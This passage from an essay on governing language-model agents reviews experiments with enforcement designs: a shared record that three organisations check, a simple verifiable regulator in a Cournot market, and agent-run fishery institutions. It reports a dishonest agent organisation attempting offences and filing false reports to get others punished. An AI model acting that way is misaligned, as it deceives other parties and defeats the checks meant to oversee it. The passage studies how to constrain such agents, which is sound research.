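The researchers then replaced the host with a record that all three organisations checked. An action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it. The dishonest organisation tried the same tricks, but no offence succeeded and no false report led to a punishment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected this result from the design, and the agents could not attack the record itself.

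One honest organisation among the other two is enough to block an offence under this arrangement. But the same rule would let one hostile organisation block everything the others do. The experiment didn't test this, because the dishonest organisation judged the others' actions fairly. Requiring only a majority would remove the veto, but two dishonest organisations could then approve each other's offences.

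A regulator can also be much simpler than the agents it governs, which is the best reply to the objection. The one in the Cournot market was an ordinary program with five possible states for each firm. A model checker could examine every sequence of warnings, fines and suspensions it might produce, but couldn't examine everything the firms' language models might do. The system that refused offences didn't depend on the agents' willingness to comply. Premise 2 of the argument from individual constraints then has to hold for the enforcing program, and for the agents only where that program can't intervene.

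This reply is weaker if language-model agents write the rules themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let agents that shared a fishery propose and vote on catch limits, penalties and the removal of members. Self-government raised the proportion of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep everyone alive. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that even if AI systems become able to design and run such institutions, people should have a say in the values behind them for as long as people bear the consequences.
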